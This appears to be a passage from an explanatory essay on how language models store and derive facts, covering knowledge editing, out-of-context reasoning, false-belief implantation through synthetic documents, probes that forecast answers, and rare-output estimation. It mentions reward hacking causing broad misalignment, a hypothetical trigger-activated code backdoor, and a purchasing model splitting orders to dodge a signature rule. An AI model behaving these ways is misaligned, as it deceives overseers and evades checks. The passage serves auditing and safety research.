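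These scores reflect damage done by the edits as well as the model's failure to draw consequences. After ROME edited GPT-2, only 38% of the facts that should have stayed the same did. Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models and found that the model still gave the old answer in only 21–27% of them. In the others, it said that the answer was unknown or produced something else that was wrong. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes a related effect, in which an edit changes unrelated facts because their representations are close to that of the edited fact. Edits evidently affect other facts, but often not the ones that logically depend on the edited fact.

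If a model still gives the old consequence after an edit, that is evidence that it stored the consequence separately. For example, if an edit moves a footballer to a foreign club and the model still gives the old country of residence, it presumably learned the country as a separate fact instead of deriving it from the club. For ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 54% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Separately stored consequences may explain this difference, because the training data would have stated many more of them for popular subjects.

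### A city that no document names

Some consequences do get into the weights without appearing in any document. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between named cities and five hidden cities, which were identified only by labels like "City 50337". One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each had about 5,000 examples, with some random error in the distances, and every named city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one.

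When asked which city City 50337 was, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. In other experiments, it learned 19 simple functions from single input-output pairs. It could then write most of them as code and invert them, although it had seen only the forward direction. The researchers suggest that it avoided the reversal curse because it already knew how to invert functions like *x* + 14. It was much worse at combining two learned functions, with accuracy only 6 percentage points above the baseline.

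Here, GPT-3.5 did worse with the examples in its prompt than after training on them. With up to 200 examples in the prompt, it failed to identify the cities at all. This makes it unlikely that the fine-tuned model recalled its training examples and worked out the city when asked, so it must have inferred the cities during training.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) proposes how this happens. The model already represents Paris, and many of its later computations use that representation. The easiest way to predict all the distances is to learn one vector that pushes the activations at "City 50337" towards it. Training such a vector directly and adding it to the activations at the code name gave similar results. If this is right, the fine-tuned model stores a link from City 50337 to Paris rather than separate facts about the city's country or food. It retrieves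 those facts through the link when a question requires them, much as swapping *France* for *China* changed the capital, the language and the currency together in Claude. The model had no such existing concept to link to Daphne Barrington's film.

Models also draw more of these consequences when a linear probe can read the relevant knowledge from their activations before fine-tuning. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, assigned an arbitrary animal to each answer of a familiar relation. For the relation between a city and its continent, for example, Europe was a crab and Asia a zebra. They then fine-tuned models on facts such as that the emblem of Paris in a certain novel is a crab, without mentioning continents, and tested whether the models gave Munich a crab too. They did this with 70 relations and 11 models. Within each model,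 success correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear probe could read the original relation before fine-tuning. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the relation, the number of examples and how often the subjects appeared in training text. When a model gave Munich a zebra, Asia was often among the probe's top predictions for Munich.

Mehri and Schütze call a fact *inert* if a model can recall it but not build on it. Their result connects claims A and B, because it suggests that the features researchers can find most easily are also the ones from which a model draws further conclusions during training. But the result is a correlation, and the model had to guess the rule about emblems, which did not strictly follow from what it had read.

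### Facts implanted through thousands of documents

A single sentence may be too little to learn from. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One of the facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

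The researchers then had the model write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The answers were mostly consistent with the implanted fact, unless the fact was absurd. Stating the fact in a persuasive prompt worked about as well on these tasks. But when another model argued against the fact over four turns, the prompted model often abandoned it, while the model trained on documents usually didn't. A recent method for editing weights did badly on nearly all the tests.

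Truth probes trained on ordinary statements also classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers looked for any direction in its activations that separated implanted falsehoods from truths, and found one that identified most of the falsehoods. It missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training, and three out of five about slightly earlier events. The linear test therefore failed to distinguish only the most plausible falsehoods from real knowledge.

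This shows that the models could derive the consequences after training, but it is weaker evidence that the weights stored them. The documents were based on a long description of a world in which the fact was true, including its likely implications, so they may have stated some of the tested consequences outright. A model can also estimate a maintenance budget by reasoning in writing from the oven temperature. The beliefs were not always consistent either. One model used an inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to find errors in a text.

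Models that learn *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, sometimes begin to behave badly in general. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) first trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then described it favourably, but still became broadly misaligned when they learned to do it. Telling a model during the reward-hacking training that the behaviour was acceptable prevented the misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add new associations but do not easily override old ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept whatever facts a marked part of the prompt contains. These models believed the facts more firmly than an ordinary model would, but gave them up under pressure more easily than models trained on documents about a single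 fact.

### Learned but out of reach

In experiments from the 1920s onwards, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they were hungry later, they went straight to the food. Psychologists call this *latent learning*, since the rats had learned something they had no use for at the time. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability, and that the reversal curse is one symptom. They predict the following pattern for a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle":

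| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Wrong |

In one of their tests, which did not involve word order, they trained a transformer on many codebooks, each listing replacements for 40 symbols. The training texts included the full definition of every codebook and messages encoded with it. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message. The model could recite these definitions, and it could encode the missing symbols if the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, its accuracy on those symbols was close to zero, so the weights contained the information only in a form the model could use for recitation.

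Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers put the relevant training document back into the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. This *retrieval* lets the model use information in the prompt, which is easier than recalling it from the weights. It worked well only if the training data included texts in which one part helps predict another. Without such texts, accuracy with retrieval was about 12% on reversals and 6% on the codebooks. The researchers selected the relevant document themselves, whereas a real system would have to find it.

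Models did better where similarity could replace inference. If a model has learned that birds have wings and that eagles resemble other birds, it can answer that eagles have wings even if that fact never appeared in its training text. The facts about zebras and overcoats are probably of this kind, so a model may pick up many mundane implications without extra training and still miss a simple reversal.

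Variety in the training texts helps for a similar reason. In earlier experiments on invented biographies, Allen-Zhu found that models could memorise over 99% of the facts and still answer almost no questions about people for whom they had seen no example questions. Rewriting the biographies in several ways improved their answers. Balesni and colleagues found that models failed completely at combining two separately trained facts. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes this failure to fine-tuning storing a fact as an answer to say rather than as an entity for the next step to look up.

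The order of training also affects whether a model can draw consequences from a fact. After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", models can often correctly answer which language people speak in John Doe's city. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, attribute this to two sets of components. One set stores the new fact, and the other, already present from the original training, retrieves it and uses it to produce an answer. They argue that a model develops the second set when it is trained on an implication of a fact it has already stored. If the implication comes first, the model has no stored fact to use and can only memorise the sentence. They also found that models can store facts in both early and late layers, and that a fact generalises differently depending on where it is stored. This fits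 the earlier evidence that a fact must be in the right layers to serve as a particular step in a chain.

### Training on a model's own deductions

When a model can derive a consequence in a prompt but its weights lack it, one remedy is to have the model derive it and then train on the result. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) describes the goal as a model that is *coherent*, meaning that the statements it assigns high probability are compatible, and *complete*, meaning that it also assigns high probability to whatever they imply. Such a model would be the logically omniscient believer of Hintikka's logic. To move towards this goal, the model generates statements that follow from a given document or contradict it. For example, it might generate "The UK is famous for country music" from "Country music originated in the United Kingdom".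 *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that adding such inferences to the training data improved generalisation on several tests.

This can store chosen consequences but not all of them, for the same reason that a model can't store every three-step chain. Lampinen and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide during training which inferences will be useful later. Even a stored consequence may be inactive in most runs. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* copied selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one and found that a new fact can reach the output in two ways. The model can add it to the activations while it reads the entity's name, or recall it only at the last position before the answer. In some cases, recall at the last position was enough by itself. The fact is then in the weights but may not be in the activations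 at the name, so a probe there could miss it.

Another approach leaves the facts stored in the weights unchanged and teaches the model to look for their consequences when asked a question. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) rewarded models for reaching correct answers through long chains of thought. The trained models drew many of the consequences they had previously missed, including some that followed from new facts not covered in this training. So a model's failure to answer immediately is poor evidence that it cannot derive a consequence.

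Pure reversals remained difficult even with written reasoning. The models still could not go directly from a description to a name. Instead, they proposed candidate names and checked each one in the direction they had learned, which got them well above chance. Asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*, such a model might suggest several directors, recall what each had made, and stop at Daphne Barrington. This works only if the right name is among the candidates, so a model may be able to derive a reversed fact about a name it readily produces but not about an obscure one.

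## Predicting a model's conclusions without running it

Researchers usually ask a model questions to find out which conclusions it can draw. According to claim C, there is in general no other way, because nobody can determine the implications of what a model has learned without running it.

Claim C is trivially true in one sense. A forward pass is a long list of simple operations such as multiplication and addition, and anyone who works through them on paper and gets the exact output has run the model, only very slowly. The claim is more interesting if it means that no method both takes much less computation than running the model and is accurate enough to be useful. This could be true for some questions and false for others. One run is usually enough to see what a model answers to one prompt, so a shortcut would save little. But checking whether any of a trillion possible prompts would lead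 to a dangerous answer could take a trillion runs, which a shortcut could avoid.

### Reasons to expect no shortcut

When a model writes out its reasoning, later steps depend on earlier ones. If it calculates a product in its third line and uses it in its seventh, predicting the seventh line requires that product or another way to get the same result. The activations at the end of the question can't always contain the product, because a single pass has too few layers for some problems.

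Randomness also limits prediction, because most systems pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose a model begins a proof by induction 60% of the time and by contradiction 40% of the time, and only the induction works. Before the model writes the first word, the best possible forecast from its activations is a 60% chance that the proof will succeed. A long answer involves thousands of these random choices.

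For safety, the most serious problem is behaviour that appears only on inputs nobody has tried. Suppose a model that writes code adds a security flaw only when a file mentions a certain company. If one prompt in a billion includes such a file, 10,000 random test runs have a 99.999% chance of missing the flaw. The activations from those runs may look normal too, because no prompt met the condition.

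### Computational irreducibility

In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram named the general idea behind these doubts. He called a process *computationally irreducible* if no calculation can reach its outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. His best-known examples are *cellular automata*, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule produces each row from the one above. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is black. If the top row has a single black cell, the black cells below it match the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, so a quick formula gives the colour of any cell, even in the millionth row. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell turns black if either its upper-left neighbour is black or at least one of the other two cells above it is, but not both. Yet the pattern looks random, and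 Wolfram conjectured that it has no comparable shortcut.

A model that reasons in writing also builds each step on the previous ones. If this process is irreducible, the only way to learn the conclusion is to run the model.

Part of this argument is a theorem for transformers in general. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer able to write enough steps can carry out any polynomial-time computation. A method that predicted every such transformer's final answer in far fewer steps would therefore speed up all of these computations, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved impossible in the 1960s. So no such method works for all possible weights and prompts.

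But this doesn't establish claim C for the models people use. The theorem doesn't settle whether a trained model, on ordinary prompts, is more like Rule 30 or Rule 90. It also concerns exact answers, and a rough or average figure is often enough. For example, about half of the cells in the middle column of Rule 30's pattern are black, which someone could guess without computing a single row. A long analysis of one model might also be worthwhile if it made thousands of later predictions possible with little computation.

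### Probes that forecast success

Researchers can already predict whether a model's answer will be right. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) gave trivia questions to six open models and saved the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. For each model, they averaged the activations separately for questions it went on to answer correctly and questions it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Projecting a new question's activations onto this direction gives a score.

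The measure of success is the *AUROC*, the chance that a question the model will get right scores higher than one it will get wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. The comparison method was a classifier whose only input was a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a different model. Both methods were trained only on trivia questions. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test questions | Direction in the activations | Classifier using only the question |
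|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50 | 0.57 |

For the other five models, the classifier did slightly better than the direction on trivia, so some questions can be recognised as hard without access to the model. But the classifier's accuracy fell much more than the direction's on other kinds of factual question. The activations therefore contain information about what a particular model knows. A direction that worked well could be found from only 160 examples. Questions that models said they didn't know the answer to tended to have the lowest scores.

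The direction did little better than chance on word problems for any of the models. This is partly a failure of transfer, because probes trained on mathematics do better. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations from just before the reply, using mathematics and coding problems. The probes often had an AUROC above 0.7. They used the probes to choose which model in a group should answer each problem. On one set of mathematics problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at 70% lower cost. The forecasts were accurate enough for choosing a model and cost less than running every model, which counts against a sweeping version of claim C.

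Longer reasoning made the forecasts worse. The researchers set OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to low, medium and high reasoning effort. Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% at low effort to 92.0% at high effort, but the AUROC of the linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may still have been present but harder to read. But on another set of problems, nonlinear probes got worse even faster than linear ones. Linear probes were about equally good at every setting at predicting how hard people find a problem. These results are roughly what we would expect from claim C, since the more a model works out in writing, the less its activations reveal beforehand about how well it will do.

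Other probes follow the reasoning as the model writes it. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, found that a classifier could predict, before the model had generated any tokens, whether its chain of thought would succeed. Reading later steps did not always improve the prediction. A language model that read only the generated text predicted less accurately. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a signal of eventual correctness appears within the first few tokens of reasoning, even after controlling for problem difficulty.

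All of these probes need at least one forward pass over the question. They skip only generating the answer, much as the linear maps for single relations skip the later layers.

### Knowing that an answer will be right

A forecast of whether a model will answer correctly also contains much less information than the answer. If a question has 1,000 equally likely answers, identifying the model's answer takes about ten bits, while "right" or "wrong" is at most one bit. Someone who knows the correct answer can predict the model's answer from a forecast that it will be right. But if the question is open, that forecast gives almost no information about what the model will conclude.

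Predicting the answer directly is harder, especially when the model makes a mistake. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained to predict which of several options a model's answer would give. For 155 wrong answers, the probe chose the correct option 70% of the time and the option the model gave only 17% of the time. In pairs of answers to the same question that ended in different options, the probe followed each answer's own option 54% of the time, which was no better than chance. The activations evidently favoured the correct option before something later in the reasoning led the model to a different one. A probe like this would look accurate on easy questions, where the model is usually right.

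Exact answers also seem to become readable much later than signs of success. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes work in which the answers could be read only one or two steps before the chain of thought ended. In *Why2Speak* (2026), researchers probed for a model's decision at four points in its written reasoning. Up to three quarters of the way through, the probes' AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as for a prediction from the text alone. At the end it was 0.98, but by then the activations may only have reflected a decision the model had already written down.

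A model could settle some questions before it starts to reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes checking this for yes-or-no questions by fitting a probe to the model's activations at the colon after "Let's think step by step". If the probe can predict the final answer from them, the reasoning that follows may only justify that answer. One forward pass would then be enough to predict the model's conclusion on such questions.

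### Rare outputs from fewer runs

Researchers can estimate how often a model will do something across a range of inputs, rather than predict its answer to one question. The usual method is *sampling*, which means running the model on random inputs and counting how often the event occurs. This fails for rare events. An event that happens once in a million runs will probably not appear in 10,000 runs, so a sample of that size can't distinguish it from one that happens once in a trillion.

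*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to better estimate how often a particular token would be a model's top prediction. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, used transformers with one, two and four layers and inputs made of random tokens of a certain type, such as fragments of Python code. They chose tokens that about four billion runs had shown to be the top prediction for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs.

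*Importance sampling* looks for inputs that make the token more likely, tests mostly those, and then corrects for having favoured them. If the method tests an input 1,000 times as often as it would normally occur, each success with that input counts as a thousandth of a success. In general, an input *x* gets the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is its normal probability and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test.

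The other approach collects activation vectors from the end of the network and splits each into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 vectors yield about four billion artificial ones. It estimates the token's probability as the share of these that would produce the token. The method can therefore detect a risk even if nobody has found an input that triggers it.

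Importance sampling and recombining activations were both better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and then gives an estimate of zero. Recombining activations tends to give estimates that are too high, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of activations pass one threshold, a tenth of those pass the next, and so on, six thresholds reach one in a million. This method was usually more accurate in the one-layer and four-layer models, but recombination could still be better where missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm.

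Importance sampling also helps estimate the risks from harmful requests to chatbots. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 samples drawn this way gave about the same estimates for most requests as 10,000 ordinary samples. All of these methods still require running the model, but fewer times.

### Estimates from the weights alone

The Alignment Research Center's larger aim is to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example where this could take far fewer runs than sampling. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, while sampling catastrophes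 directly would take about 10¹⁸. If the analysis were wrong and a single trigger caused all three conditions, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it follows from the structure of the network and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Its central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. More exactly, for every network there should be an explanation, not much longer than the list of weights, that makes the following possible. In about the time that *N* runs take, a mechanistic method gets an average squared error of at most

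variance of the output ÷ *N*

which is the error of sampling with *N* runs. The explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer, so ARC requires it to work for many randomly chosen versions of the question. People might not be able to understand the explanation, as long as an algorithm can use it.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, May 2026) presents a method that estimates the average output of wide feed-forward networks with random weights. It runs no inputs through the network and is more efficient than averaging over sampled inputs. In the simplest case, the network is one unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If its input follows the standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, whereas an average over 100 random inputs would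 typically be off by about 0.06. In a wide random network, each unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and the sum again roughly follows a bell curve. The method can therefore estimate each layer's averages, variances and correlations from those of the layer before. It also tracks some of the ways in which the activations depart from a bell curve.

For networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network.

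These networks were untrained, however. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method ignores departures from the bell curve that training can make important. The Center's *AlgZoo* shows that even tiny trained networks are hard to predict, using networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list. For one with 10 weights and a list of two numbers, a short analysis correctly predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. For one with 32 weights, the researchers could roughly match sampling. They could not do so for one with 432 weights, which is right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten numbers, and they would regard success there as a major breakthrough. A language model with seven billion weights is about 16 million times larger than that network.

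Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture is bold. It implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. They suggest testing it on other problems, including the average behaviour of cellular automata. The conjecture concerns only averages and probabilities, so even if it is true, someone might estimate that a model solves 93% of problems of a certain type without learning any of its solutions.

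### What an auditor can learn from activations

An auditor who reads a model's activations can see what is active on the inputs they have tried. To find a conclusion the model hasn't yet drawn, they need a prompt that leads the model to draw it.

Suppose a company lets a model buy its supplies, and the instructions say that any order above $10,000 needs a manager's signature. Under that rule, someone could buy a $14,000 machine without a signature by paying for it in two orders of $7,000. While the model reads the instructions, an auditor might find features for the spending limit and the signature. But if the model thinks of splitting an order only when it has a reason to, its activations will contain nothing about splitting orders yet, and the auditor can infer little from that about what the model would do later. If the auditor uses another language model to describe the activations, that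 second model might come up with the trick itself, even if the first model hasn't.

A better test is to give the model an urgent request for the machine while the manager is away. If it then considers splitting the order, an auditor may be able to read the idea from its activations even if the model never writes it down, just as Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate values at filler tokens. But this works only if the auditor thinks of the right situation. A model might split orders only for one supplier, or only in the last week of the financial year.

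Supporters of weight-based analysis hope to remove this dependence on the auditor's imagination. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director accepts that claim C holds today. Currently, the only way to find out how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of mathematics problem is to run it and count. But the director argues that people have eventually explained nearly every surprising pattern they found in a computation, whether it involved colliding billiard balls or prime numbers. On this view, language models are harder to explain only because they are much larger. The director thinks explanations very likely exist, but sees a less than even chance that finding them is not much harder than training the model. He or she gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

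Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing except what it outputs for each input. If someone did this to a model's weights, no practical analysis of the finished model could replace running it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore proposes recording structure as it forms during training, which an outside auditor with only the finished weights could not do. It also acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning such structure into better estimates.

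If the programme succeeded, the company could estimate how often its model would split orders in response to likely requests, before the model received any. That estimate could be enough to decide whether to let the model spend money, though it would not list everything the model might conclude.
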